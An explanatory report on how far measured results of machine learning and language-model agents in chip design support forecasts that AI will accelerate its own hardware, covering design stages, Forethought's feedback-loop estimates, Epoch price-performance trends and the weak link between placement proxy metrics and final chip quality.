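# How far measured results in chip design support claims that AI will speed up its own hardware

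## How a chip is designed and what counts as a gain

Chip design is the work of turning a statement of what a circuit should do into a drawing precise enough for a factory to print. A modern processor holds billions of transistors, so engineers do almost all of this work with software called electronic design automation (EDA). Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, dominate the EDA market. Since about 2020, these companies and several chip makers have added machine learning to the software, and AI systems now help write, lay out and check designs for the chips that AI runs on. Some forecasters expect a feedback loop in which better AI designs better chips and better chips make better AI possible. Whether the measured results support that expectation depends on the details of the design process, because a gain at one stage of a chip project can disappear at the next.

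### From specification to working silicon

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides a chip project into thirteen stages, from planning to volume production. Planners first write a specification that sets the market, the schedule and the targets for power, performance and area. Architects then decide, for example, how many arithmetic units the chip has, how much memory sits beside them, and how much of the die (the rectangle of silicon) each block may occupy. They test these choices in rough simulations, but the speed of this work depends mostly on human judgement.

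Engineers next write the register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what the chip's logic does in each clock cycle. It looks like a computer program, but it specifies circuits that all operate at once. In most large chips only 20–30% of the RTL is custom, according to Wong and colleagues, and the rest is mostly blocks that the company licenses or reuses, such as memory controllers.

Verification comes next and checks whether the RTL does what the specification requires. In simulation, software feeds the design millions of random but legal inputs and compares the outputs with those of a reference model. A full round on a complex chip can take thousands of processor-core-hours. Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every possible input, but the proof engines run out of capacity on wide arithmetic blocks, so teams use both methods. Teams meet most test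 goals quickly, but the last tenth can take weeks of hand-written tests, so both engineering time and computing capacity limit the speed of verification.

Estimates of verification's share of a chip project vary, partly because they measure different things. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 participants, puts it at roughly half of project time. Wong and colleagues give up to 70% of effort, and *Verification and Validation (V&V)-in-the-Loop for RISC-V Design* (2026) gives "over 60–70%" of effort. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, cite estimates of over 50% of spending. Siemens sells verification tools and has an interest in a high number. Still, verification has as strong a claim as any stage to be the largest.

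Once the team freezes the RTL, synthesis software translates it into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The factory or a supplier provides the gates as a catalogue of small ready-made circuits called standard cells. Another program then proves that the netlist computes the same function as the RTL.

Physical design turns the netlist into a layout. Engineers first decide where the large blocks, mostly memories, go on the die. This step is called macro placement. Wong and colleagues count it as part of floorplanning, while *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (2024) counts it as the first phase of placement. Software then lays out the power grid, places millions of standard cells, builds the network that carries the clock signal, and routes the wires through a stack of metal layers. Each step constrains the later ones. A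 poor floorplan forces a poor placement, and *OpenLayout* (2026) explains that the placement determines how much congestion and timing margin remain for the clock network and the wires.

Google Research's *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that human experts iterate for weeks on the arrangement of blocks, and that computing the true power, performance and area of a single arrangement takes many hours, sometimes more than a day. A complete pass through the design software takes months even for large teams, according to *VeriLoC* (2025), and engineers often repeat placement and routing many times.

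Final checks, or signoff, confirm that the layout obeys the factory's geometric rules and matches the netlist, and that signals arrive on time across the expected range of temperature, voltage and manufacturing variation. The team then sends the design to the factory, a step called tape-out. Mistakes become expensive at this point. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) cites an estimate of more than $30 million for one set of masks, the plates that print each layer, on a 2-nanometre process.

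The factory then sets the schedule. Wong and colleagues give 8–12 weeks from tape-out to first silicon in one passage and 3–4 months of fabrication in another. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) cites 2021 figures from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US trade body, of about 12 weeks on average and 14–20 weeks for advanced processes. AI accelerators use advanced processes, so the longer figures suit them better. Customers can save several weeks by paying for priority, but faster design software shortens little of this interval beyond the computation that prepares the masks.

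When the first chips return, engineers boot them, run software on them, probe their signals and stress them at high temperature, typically for 72 to 168 hours. If they find a fault that firmware cannot work around, they revise the layout, buy at least some new masks and wait for the factory to make new chips. Such revisions are normal. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents who work on custom chips reported success with the first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024.

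According to Krishna and colleagues, a leading-edge design takes 18–36 months, hundreds of engineers and well over $400 million from start to finish. Durations for single stages are harder to find, so Wang's model of a complete project assumes the share of time each stage takes. Wang states that these shares are not industry medians. The table applies them to an illustrative 24-month project.

| Part of the project | Wang's assumed share | Months out of 24 | What mostly sets the pace |
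|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and RTL | 15% | 3.6 | Engineers |
| Verification and debugging | 35% | 8.4 | Engineers and computer time |
| Integration and physical design | 20% | 4.8 | Computer time, with engineers between runs |
| Manufacture, packaging and production test | 20% | 4.8 | The factory |
| Testing and qualification of the first chips | 10% | 2.4 | Engineers and laboratory time |

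The shares look reasonable. Verification takes half of the time before tape-out, in line with the Siemens survey if its respondents counted only the time up to tape-out, and the manufacturing row fits the factory's own figures. The strict sequence is the least realistic part, because real stages overlap and sometimes repeat. Programmers write firmware on emulators during physical design, and engineers may have to go back to the RTL after a timing failure late in the layout.

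### Four terms for reading a result

Engineers judge a finished design by its power, performance and area (PPA). Power is the electricity the chip draws, performance is usually its clock rate or its speed on a set task, and area is the silicon it occupies, which drives its cost. The processor core that Krishna and colleagues built with an AI agent runs at an estimated 1.48 GHz and occupies 2,809 square micrometres, but their table of key metrics lists no power figure. That omission matters because designers can trade one quantity for another. Stronger gates, for example, switch faster but leak more current.

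A technology node is a generation of manufacturing process, with a name such as "7 nanometres" or "N2". The name no longer matches the size of any particular feature on the chip. If a company moves an unchanged design from a 7-nanometre to a 3-nanometre process, the chip will normally be smaller and more efficient. A fair comparison of design methods therefore keeps the node fixed.

The baseline is the method, tool or human design that a new method is compared with. Suppose an AI system's layout draws 10% less power than one a commercial tool produces on its default settings, and 1% less than one that specialists have tuned for a month. Both percentages are accurate, but a company with good specialists would gain only the 1%.

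A post-route result is the PPA that the tools estimate once every component is placed and every wire is routed. Earlier estimates are based on guesses about the wires, which on advanced nodes account for more of the delay than the transistors do. Suppose a chip's slowest signal path takes 0.20 nanoseconds according to an estimate before routing, which permits a 5 GHz clock. If the router then has to take the wire around a crowded region and the delay grows to 0.22 nanoseconds, the clock drops to about 4.5 GHz. Wang therefore warns against treating estimates made after synthesis, placement and routing as the same evidence. Even the post-route number is a prediction that only measurements on manufactured chips can confirm.

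### Better, sooner, or with fewer people

Reports that AI "improves chip design" mix three different claims. The first is that AI yields a better chip for the same effort. According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, OpenAI claims that AI assistance improved one multiplier circuit in its Jalapeño chip by 56% over a human baseline. The second is that AI yields the same chip sooner. OpenAI (2026) says Jalapeño took nine months from initial design to tape-out, with its own models speeding up parts of the work, while Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the first hiring. The third is that AI replaces engineers' labour. Architect Labs says that two human architects specified its Redwood accelerator and that AI wrote and verified the logic, but no factory has yet made the chip.

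Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. A team that produces layouts faster may use the saved time to try more of them, which improves PPA but leaves the tape-out date unchanged. A company may need fewer engineer-hours and still wait as long for its simulations and wafers. A 56% gain in a multiplier improves the whole chip by far less, because most of the chip is other circuitry.

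Labour savings are the hardest of the three to interpret, because engineers usually spend the saved hours on the same project. Igor Markov, a chip design researcher, gives a modest example in Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*. Engineers often describe a chip's power grid in ordinary language, which somebody then has to translate into a form that the tools accept. AI has cut that job from a couple of days to a couple of hours, though people still check the output. Markov expects such help to let teams produce more, and he does not expect them to shrink for now. This is one expert's impression, but it is consistent with verification teams being unable to hire fast enough.

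A claim of a better chip needs post-route PPA on the same node against a strong baseline, a claim of a faster project needs calendar time on comparable chips with the same start and end points, and a claim of saved labour needs the engineer-hours taken to reach the same standard of correctness. For labour, Wang's condition is useful: the hours should be counted until a responsible reviewer can accept the design, because the code may still be wrong when a program emits it.

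### Tools that search and tools that write

The first generation of AI design tools, from about 2020, searches for better layouts or tool settings. Engineers still decide what to build and what to optimise, and they supply a finished netlist, constraints and a target. The software proposes a layout or a combination of settings, runs some or all of the design flow, scores the result, and uses the score to choose its next proposal. Google's macro placement method searches over the positions of blocks, while DSO.ai, a Synopsys product, searches over options for the design flow. Synopsys's own figures for DSO.ai are more than 100 production tape-outs and a power reduction of 25% in the best case.

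The second generation, language-model agents, arrived in 2025 and 2026. These agents write RTL and test code, run the EDA tools, read the reports and revise the design. Krishna and colleagues gave their agent a 219-word requirements document for a small processor core. The agent drafted a design, wrote each module with its own tests, and then checked the core's behaviour against Spike, a standard software model of the same instruction set. When the two differed, it searched the recorded signals for the cause and corrected the code. After the tests passed, it read the timing reports and rewrote parts of the RTL to raise the clock rate. The agent produced several complete layouts in twelve hours.

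The core is a real achievement, but a small one compared with designing an AI accelerator. It reached 1.48 GHz, short of the requested 1.6 GHz, and its speed roughly matches that of a low-end Intel laptop processor from 2011. The design uses an academic model of a 7-nanometre process and has not been manufactured. In *Design Conductor 2.0*, a successor system worked for about 80 hours and built an accelerator for one step of running language models. That accelerator targeted an FPGA, a chip whose logic users can reconfigure, so the project did not need to make masks or manufacture a chip.

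The difference between the generations matters for verification. A search over layouts doesn't change the chip's logic, and a mathematical check can prove that it hasn't. An agent that writes RTL creates new logic, all of which has to be verified, and verification is the slowest part of the project. Wang describes how an agent can settle on one reading of a vague requirement and then generate tests based on the same reading, so that everything passes even if the reading is wrong. Agents can also produce candidate designs faster than simulators and engineers can examine them, so that more code leads to fewer accepted changes.

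Some work belongs to both generations. Borivoje Nikolić and Sagar Karandikar at Berkeley built ArchAgent, which uses a language model to propose the logic that decides which data a processor's fast memory discards. In two days it found a policy that raised instructions per clock cycle 5.3% above the previous best on Google's multi-core workloads. On an older single-core benchmark that researchers had already worked on extensively, it took 18 days to find a 0.9% gain. Karandikar told Tom's Hardware that the project still needed "a lot of human guidance".

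Many ordinary engineering teams use AI, but few have integrated it broadly into their work. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of the 604 participants report using it in verification beyond trials, most often to trace bugs and generate tests, and 9.0% describe it as broadly integrated across their verification work.

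## How forecasts turn better chip design into faster AI progress

Forecasting how fast AI will improve takes more than evidence that engineering teams widely use AI tools. It also requires estimates of how much chips improve with more research and how much better chips then add to that research. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) attempt both estimates in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, written for the research organisation Forethought. They describe a "chip technology feedback loop" in which AI takes over the thinking that people now do at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the lithography machines TSMC needs. The resulting chips supply more computation, which yields better AI, which is then used to improve chips further.

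Davidson and colleagues treat two other loops separately: AI improving its own software, and robots building more chip factories. They present all of this as a rough research note and warn that they have less confidence in its methods and conclusions.

### What r means

Whether a feedback loop speeds up progress depends on a number that Davidson and colleagues call r, the number of times the output doubles when the cumulative input doubles. For chips, the output is the computation that a dollar buys, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of AI. The input is the total research effort to date, because today's chips build on earlier engineers' work.

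Their example starts with a system that has accumulated 200 units of input, produces 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of it. The 2 reinvested units raise the input by 1%. Once the input has grown to 400 units, another 1% takes 4 units, so output has to reach 40 to keep growth steady. If r is 1, output reaches 40 and growth stays at 1%. If r is 2, output doubles twice to 80, the system reinvests 8 units, and growth rises to 2%. If r is one half, output reaches only about 28 and growth falls to 0.7%.

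When the system reinvests a fixed share of its output, each doubling of the input takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. With r at 1.2, which Davidson and colleagues cite as an estimate for AI software, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. With r at 4, roughly their final estimate for chips, each takes an eighth as long. They illustrate this acceleration with the human population, which took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million and about 60 years to grow from 1.6 billion to 3.2 billion.

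### How the estimate for chips comes to about 4

| What r covers | r | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs to hardware research | about 5 | The history of computation per dollar, from an earlier report by Davidson |
| Human thinking only | about 3 | An assumption that thinking makes up 60% of the inputs |
| Thinking, with the benefit of training better models | about 6 | Davidson's lower estimate of what extra training computation is worth |
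| The same, after the easiest improvements run out | about 4 | Judgement |

The cut from 5 to 3 multiplies the figure by 0.6. This is reasonable if thinking can substitute fairly well for other inputs, such as test wafers and laboratory equipment. If researchers already spend much of their time waiting for test wafers, doubling the amount of thinking will yield less than three doublings of output.

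The rise from 3 to 6 reflects two benefits of better chips. A company with chips twice as good can run twice as many copies of its AI and can also train a more capable model. Davidson estimates that doubling the size of a training run doubles the value of each later operation one to two times, and the note uses the lower figure. The final drop to 4 is not based on a calculation. Davidson and colleagues then allow for a further, unspecified reduction because some experts think the current way of making chips is close to its limits, and they conclude that r is still comfortably above 1.

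The estimate of r stays above 1 under less favorable assumptions. Without the benefit from better models, and with the same proportional drop at the end, r is 2. With that benefit restored but thinking's share cut from 60% to 20%, r is about 1.3. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that the chip loop alone produces acceleration at "very roughly" 65%, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. They also note that the chip technology and chip production loops would both weaken if extra computation does not make AI much more intelligent, and that all three loops would weaken if extra intelligence does not help much with research held up by something else.

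Everything in the table depends on the 5, which *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) takes from historical data on hardware research as a whole. In that data, each doubling of all inputs went with about five doublings of computation per dollar. The estimate uses no results from machine learning in chip design, so r would still be 4 whether Google's placement method, the Synopsys tools and the agents that write RTL all worked as advertised or were all worthless. Their performance would instead change the prospect of AI doing the research at all, which the estimate assumes.

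### Time lags and physical limits

An r of 4 soon implies impossible speeds, faster than any factory works. If one doubling of research input takes a year, the next takes six and a half weeks, and the one after that takes less than six days.

Forethought therefore gives each loop a time lag. Training a leading AI model takes about three months. Bringing new technology into existing factories and printing a stock of chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years. The lags also vary within the chip technology loop. A factory can often start printing a new Nvidia design without delay, whereas ASML has to build its improved machines and chip makers have to install them first. Chip design is the quickest part of the loop, but the chips still have to be manufactured. An advanced process takes 14–20 weeks in the factory, so with three months of training, one cycle takes six to eight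 months, even if AI designs the chip instantly and the first version works. Forethought expects improving AI to shorten these lags.

According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, growth can head for infinity at a finite date only if the time for one trip around the feedback loop falls rapidly towards zero. A factory delay prevents this, and so rules out the most extreme forms of acceleration. Growth can still be faster than exponential with such a delay.

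Forethought also estimates how far chips can improve before they reach physical limits. It expects the current way of building chips to yield about two orders of magnitude, a factor of 100. The total rises to about six if engineers approach Landauer's limit, a physical bound on the energy efficiency of ordinary computation. Forethought equates six orders of magnitude to roughly two capability jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so the two orders within reach of current technology would amount to about two thirds of one such jump. Reversible computing, which escapes Landauer's limit, might allow further gains, but EDA tools will not achieve them by arranging today's circuits better.

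### What chip design results can inform

The 65% figure applies once AI has automated all the thinking in semiconductor research. Published results on AI in chip design are evidence about how much of that work AI can do on the way there, how soon, and how well.

Chip design is only part of the research that improves hardware. A tool that places memories or tunes the settings of a layout program covers some of the work at Nvidia and none at ASML, where researchers improve the optics and mechanics of lithography machines. If AI did half of all the research work at no cost and people still had to do the other half, the research could go at most twice as fast. A high r leads to explosive growth only when people have almost none of the work left to do.

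Forethought expects chip technology to resist automation for longer than AI software. Much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice outside the AI companies, the tasks are more varied, and hardware experiments happen in the physical world, where a computer can't score the results automatically. Chip design is a partial exception to the last point. A timing tool can score a layout within hours or days, before the chip is made, which is why search methods worked there early. Progress in electronic design automation is therefore likely to be faster than in the rest of semiconductor research, and a forecaster who extrapolates from it will predict full automation too early.

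More published results address the quality of AI's design work than any other factor in the forecasts. A forecast depends on whether an AI engineer works as well as a good specialist or a mediocre one. The choice of baseline and the stage of measurement also matter most when assessing quality.

### The price-performance trend since AI design tools arrived

Price-performance is the computation per second that a dollar of hardware buys. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that price-performance has grown 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), or a doubling every 1.7 years. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, dated 5 November 2026, gives the same 49% figure. For each of the twelve quarters up to the end of 2025, Epoch divided the total computing power of the AI chips sold by the money spent on them in constant dollars. The series covers 24 chips.

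An older estimate covering a longer period is lower. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, performance per dollar has grown about 32% a year since the early 2010s, doubling roughly every 2.5 years. Epoch AI's earlier introduction to its hardware database gave 30% for leading chips. Commercial AI design tools date from about 2020, which might suggest that they contributed to the rise from about 30% to 49%.

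The details do not support that reading. The long series compares chip generations, while the new one weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. The new series also covers only one big change of generation. Price-performance grew just 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, when AI tools had already been on the market for several years. It then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch's own overview describes Blackwell as continuing the 2.5-year pattern.

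Prices also affect performance per dollar, even without any engineering improvement. In Epoch's data, Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, which share one line, delivered 25% more performance per dollar at the end of 2025 than in early 2023. Epoch gives them the same specification throughout but lowers their price from $30,000 to $26,000, and inflation accounts for the rest of the gain. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered about 2.5 times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, largely because Epoch uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU but what customers pay Nvidia for the GB300, which includes Nvidia's profit. A gain of a few per cent from a better layout would not be visible among differences this large.

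Energy efficiency shows no clear acceleration either. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling every two years, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* repeats the 40%. Epoch's overview of AI chips also gives roughly 40% but pairs it with a doubling every 2.7 years, which is only 29% a year. Its comparison of two Nvidia chips fits the slower rate better, since the B200 of 2024 does three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, a gain of about 32% a year. At 29–40% a year, the 100-fold improvement that Forethought thinks is still possible with current chip technology would take 14 to 18 years.

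These measures rest on peak performance, and useful performance can grow faster. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The difference comes from memory and the links between chips, which peak arithmetic leaves out. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) report early tests in which Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, ran one large language model at five times the performance per dollar of a Blackwell system. They credit Nvidia's joint design of the whole system. The tests used engineering samples and a single model. If the result holds, a second large jump in a short series would make the post-2023 trend look even steeper, but attributing that jump to design software would require knowing what the software contributed.

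### Where Nvidia's gains came from

In *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, reports that the performance of a single Nvidia chip at running AI models rose about 5,000-fold in twelve years. The table lists the factors behind this rise, which multiply to 4,800. The last column gives each factor's share of the total on a logarithmic scale, so that the shares can be added.

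| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 32 | 41% |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 3 | 13% |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2 | 8% |
| Larger die | 2 | 8% |

Dally explained the two largest items in a lecture in Singapore, which *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026) transcribes. In 2012, Nvidia's chips did AI arithmetic with 32-bit numbers because engineers had designed them for graphics. The energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so halving the length of the numbers cuts that energy to about a quarter. Nvidia has since moved to 4-bit numbers. Its engineers also created instructions that multiply whole small matrices. These save energy because a chip spends about 30 picojoules fetching and decoding each instruction but only about 1.5 on a multiply-and-add, and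 one instruction now covers 128 operations or more.

Dally's breakdown does not list layout separately, so any benefit from better placement must be counted under another factor, most plausibly the manufacturing process, since Dally used performance per watt to estimate that one. Manufacturing contributed a factor of 3 over twelve years, or slightly less than 10% a year. A design tool that cut the power of a whole chip by 10% would therefore match about a year of Nvidia's progress from manufacturing. That is a respectable contribution from software, but manufacturing has accounted for only a small part of Nvidia's overall progress.

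Comparing this breakdown with an earlier one shows what Blackwell, the newest generation, added. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law* reports a 2023 talk in which Dally attributed a 1,000-fold gain over ten years to number formats (a factor of 16), instructions (12.5), sparsity (2) and the process (2.5). The step to Blackwell added a factor of 2 from a shorter number format, 2 from joining two dies into one processor, and about 1.2 from the process. Buyers pay for both dies, so doubling the size does not increase computation per dollar. Epoch's measure multiplies operations by the number of bits, so it shows no gain when a chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

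The breakdown also gives a reason to doubt that future gains will match past ones. Epoch thinks chip designers have mostly exhausted the gains from shorter numbers, with little or no room below 4 bits. To the extent that Davidson's r of 5 reflects those gains, it overstates what further research will yield. Dally is more optimistic, and in his slides he anticipates another factor of about 10 from sparsity, number representation and more efficient movement of data. These are architectural ideas, and an AI system that helps researchers find such ideas would matter more to the forecast than one that arranges blocks.

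### From a better block to the pace of AI

Suppose an AI tool shrinks one block of a chip by 10%, and the block fills 30% of the die. The die shrinks by 3%, so the factory can fit about 3% more dies on each wafer, and each die costs about 3% less. But an AI chip also has other components, and Epoch identifies high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor, as the most expensive. If the die makes up a fifth of the cost of the finished module, a figure chosen only for illustration, the module becomes 0.6% cheaper. Nvidia may keep that saving as profit.

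Such gains can be expressed as months of ordinary progress using the trend in price-performance. At 49% a year, a 10% improvement in computation per dollar equals about 2.9 months of progress. The range is 2.3 to 3.7 months across Epoch's confidence interval, and the figure is about 4.1 months at the slower pace of the long series. The effect on AI itself can be estimated from growth in the computation developers use to train leading language models. According to Epoch's dashboard, this computation grows fivefold each year, mostly because companies spend more rather than because chips get cheaper. At that rate, a 10% better chip equals about three weeks of growth.

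| Improvement in computation per dollar | Against price-performance (1.49 times a year) | Against training computation (5 times a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% across the whole product | 2.9 months | 3 weeks |
| About 3% (the 10% smaller block, die cost only) | 4 weeks | 1 week |
| 0.6% (the same block, whole module) | 5 to 6 days | 1 to 2 days |

A single gain puts chips a few days or months ahead of the trend, but they then improve at the same rate as before. To change the rate, the gain has to recur. If AI tools added 10% to overall price-performance in every two-year generation, it would grow about 56% a year instead of 49%, and the doubling time would fall from about 21 months to 19. After ten years, price-performance would be 61% higher than without those gains. The faster growth would be hard to notice, since 56% lies well inside Epoch's interval of 36–66%. The 10% would also have to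 come on top of what conventional tools would have delivered, because EDA companies were improving their software in every generation before they added machine learning.

Savings in labour affect progress differently and could matter more. Suppose AI made everyone in semiconductor research permanently 10% more productive, at TSMC and ASML as well as at Nvidia. The cumulative research input would eventually be 10% larger than otherwise. With r at 3, the value for human thinking alone, computation per dollar would end up 33% higher, equal to almost nine months of progress at the trend rate. But this gain would arrive slowly, because most of the cumulative research has already been done. If r is 5 for all inputs and price-performance doubles every 1.7 years, the cumulative input doubles every 8.5 years, and after the first 8.5 years it would be 5% larger than without AI. If the industry's cumulative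 research has been doubling faster than that, r has recently been below 5.

A chip design tool affects only some of these researchers. Designing a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years, according to the summary table that accompanies the transcript of Dally's lecture. A tool that cut this by a tenth would free 300 person-years and save Nvidia a large sum of money. The effect on AI progress would depend on what those people did next. They might explore number formats and architectures that nobody had time for, or Nvidia might design more kinds of chip.

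Even a recurring 10% gain is not enough for the feedback loop. Acceleration, as Davidson and colleagues define it, means that each round of improvement comes faster than the last, so AI would have to contribute more in each generation, perhaps 10%, then 15%, then 25%. The start-up Ricursive Intelligence is built on this strong version of the claim. Its founders, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, led Google's work on macro placement, and they want to build AI that designs the chips on which better AI will run. One good layout can't show that AI's contribution will keep growing, and chip designers still dispute how much the founders' earlier method at Google improved layouts.

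## When the measured quantity is not the finished chip

Part of the dispute comes from what placement methods optimise. Few directly optimise the PPA of the finished chip. Most use a proxy metric for PPA that software can compute quickly early in the design flow. Many published gains are in the proxy, and a layout with a better proxy score can still result in a worse chip.

### Why placement methods train on proxies

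Google's macro placement method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. A neural network places the macros one at a time on a grid, another program places the standard cells in clusters, and the software then scores the whole arrangement. The network learns only from these scores, so it needs a large number of them.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2025), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, studied Circuit Training, the public version of Google's code. Its current settings produce 256 complete placements per training iteration, and its documentation suggests 200 iterations, so training on one block requires about 51,000 scores. Chen and Han (2026), in *PPAPlace*, ran 200 placements of ten fairly small circuits through the whole design flow, which took 3.7 hours per placement on average. At that rate, scoring 51,000 placements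 with the full flow would keep 256 machines busy for about a month. Using the proxy score instead, Cheng and colleagues trained for 400 iterations on the Ariane processor core in about 36 hours.

### Wirelength and Google's proxy cost

The most common proxy is half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL). A net is a group of components that one signal connects. To estimate how much wire a net needs, the software draws the smallest rectangle around its components and adds the rectangle's width to its height. It then sums over all nets:

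HPWL = Σₑ [(max xᵢ − min xᵢ) + (max yᵢ − min yᵢ)]

Here e runs over the nets, i runs over the components on net e, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the horizontal and vertical positions of component i. A net with components at (0, 0), (30, 10) and (20, 40) micrometres has an HPWL of 30 + 40 = 70 micrometres. Wires on a chip run only horizontally and vertically, so the real wire can't be shorter than the HPWL, but it can be longer if the router has to detour.

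Papers use "HPWL" (half-perimeter wirelength, an estimate of wire length) for two different quantities, which *BBOPlace-Bench* (2025) separates. Macro HPWL covers only the macros and is very quick to compute. Global HPWL also covers the standard cells, so the software has to place them first. According to *Reinforcement Learning Policy as Macro Regulator Rather than Macro Placer* (2024), global HPWL is typically about a hundred times larger, so a paper that reports only macro HPWL covers roughly 1% of the estimated wire length.

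Google's method minimises a weighted sum that Cheng and colleagues call the proxy cost:

Proxy cost = W + 0.5 × D + 0.5 × C

W is the estimated wirelength, scaled to a small number; D (density) measures how tightly components crowd the grid; and C (congestion) estimates how heavily the wires will load the routing tracks. The network's reward is the negative of this cost, which has no term for timing or power. Google's public code gives density a weight of 1 by default, but Cheng and colleagues used 0.5 on the advice of Google engineers. With that weight, one placement of Ariane had a W of 0.122, a D of 0.804 and a C of 0.850, so the cost was about 0.95 and wirelength contributed 13% of it.

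The method also takes shortcuts in computing the score. *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists three: the software groups standard cells into clusters, ignores where on a component its pins sit, and allows macros only at grid positions. It found that these shortcuts do little harm to the feedback. However, even an exact proxy cost might not predict the quality of the finished chip.

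### ChiPBench

*Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* introduced ChiPBench, a benchmark of 20 circuits that include general-purpose processors, graphics processors and AI processors. It runs the macro placements of six AI-based algorithms through the remaining stages of OpenROAD, an open-source set of design tools, and measures the final power, performance and area (PPA).

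By Chen and Han's account, all six algorithms produced worse PPA than Hier-RTLMP, OpenROAD's conventional macro placer. ChiPBench also compared macro HPWL with worst negative slack (WNS). Slack is the time a signal has to spare before the next clock tick, and it is negative when the signal arrives late. WNS is the shortfall on the slowest path. The correlation between the two measures was −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1, so shorter wires between macros were almost no indication that the chip would meet its clock target.

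Rankings can even reverse between placement and routing. DREAMPlace, which minimises a smooth approximation of wirelength, had the lowest half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL) but the worst timing after routing among the earlier methods that Chen and Han compared on five ChiPBench circuits. Its average worst negative slack (WNS) was 1.61 times that of Hier-RTLMP.

The benchmark's explanation is that the AI algorithms neglect regularity and dataflow. Hier-RTLMP uses the RTL hierarchy and the path data takes through the design, so it can group blocks that work on the same data. A sum over all nets gives such a path no special weight. Regular rows of memories also leave clear space for cells and wires.

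Chen and Han's ChiPBench experiments use a 45-nanometre cell library. Cheng and colleagues tested whether wirelength predicts timing better on the advanced processes that AI chips use, where wires cause most of the delay. They used commercial tools and an academic model of a 7-nanometre process, and found much the same result.

### How closely proxies follow the finished layout

Cheng and colleagues took 30 Circuit Training placements of Ariane, all with a proxy cost below 1.0, through routing and final optimisation. They then computed Kendall's rank correlation between the proxy cost and each final quantity. This is the share of placement pairs that the two quantities rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite order. The last column converts it into the share of pairs in which the layout with the lower proxy cost is also the better one, ignoring ties.

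| Final quantity | Correlation with proxy cost | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Routed wirelength | 0.402 | 70% |
| Power | 0.320 | 66% |
| Total negative slack | 0.090 | 55% |
| Area | 0.058 | 53% |
| Worst negative slack | 0.051 | 53% |

Random guessing would get 50%. With 30 placements, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of 0.2 in either direction, so the correlations in the last three rows are indistinguishable from zero. The proxy carries some information about wirelength and power, but power barely varied, staying between 502 and 506 milliwatts in nine training runs on the same design.

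These placements all scored fairly well on the proxy, and the proxy may still separate bad layouts from decent ones. That would help early in training, but not much in choosing the final layout, the one a company would build.

On BlackParrot, a design with four processor cores, Cheng and colleagues compared a human expert's layout with one from simulated annealing, an old search method that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting bad ones. The expert's layout had a proxy cost of 1.263, 44% higher than the annealed layout's 0.878. After routing, however, the expert's layout was better on every measure. It had about 1% less area, 10% less wire and 1% less power, and it missed the 1.3-nanosecond clock target by 97 picoseconds instead of 230, which allows a clock of about 716 MHz against 654 MHz. Both layouts had a wirelength term of 0.054, so the difference in proxy cost came from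 the density and congestion terms, yet the router completed both layouts without breaking the factory's geometric rules.

Chen and Han measured how the prediction improves as a design moves through the flow. They varied the settings of OpenROAD's macro placer to get 20 placements for each of ten circuits, and ranked the placements at each stage. In the table, a correlation of 1 means the ranking at that stage matches the final ranking.

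| Basis of the ranking | Average correlation with final WNS | Range across circuits | Hours per placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wirelength (HPWL) | −0.03 | −0.21 to 0.14 | under 0.01 |
| Timing before the clock network | 0.05 | −0.14 to 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Timing after the clock network | 0.38 | −0.31 to 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Timing after global routing | 0.86 | 0.78 to 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Timing after detailed routing | 1 by definition | | 3.7 |

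Global routing plans which regions each wire will cross, and detailed routing then assigns the exact tracks. Global routing provides most of the useful information, with about a twentieth of the compute of the full run. Timing analysis before global routing predicted the final order of the placements barely better than wirelength did. Chen and Han have so far studied placements from only one placer.

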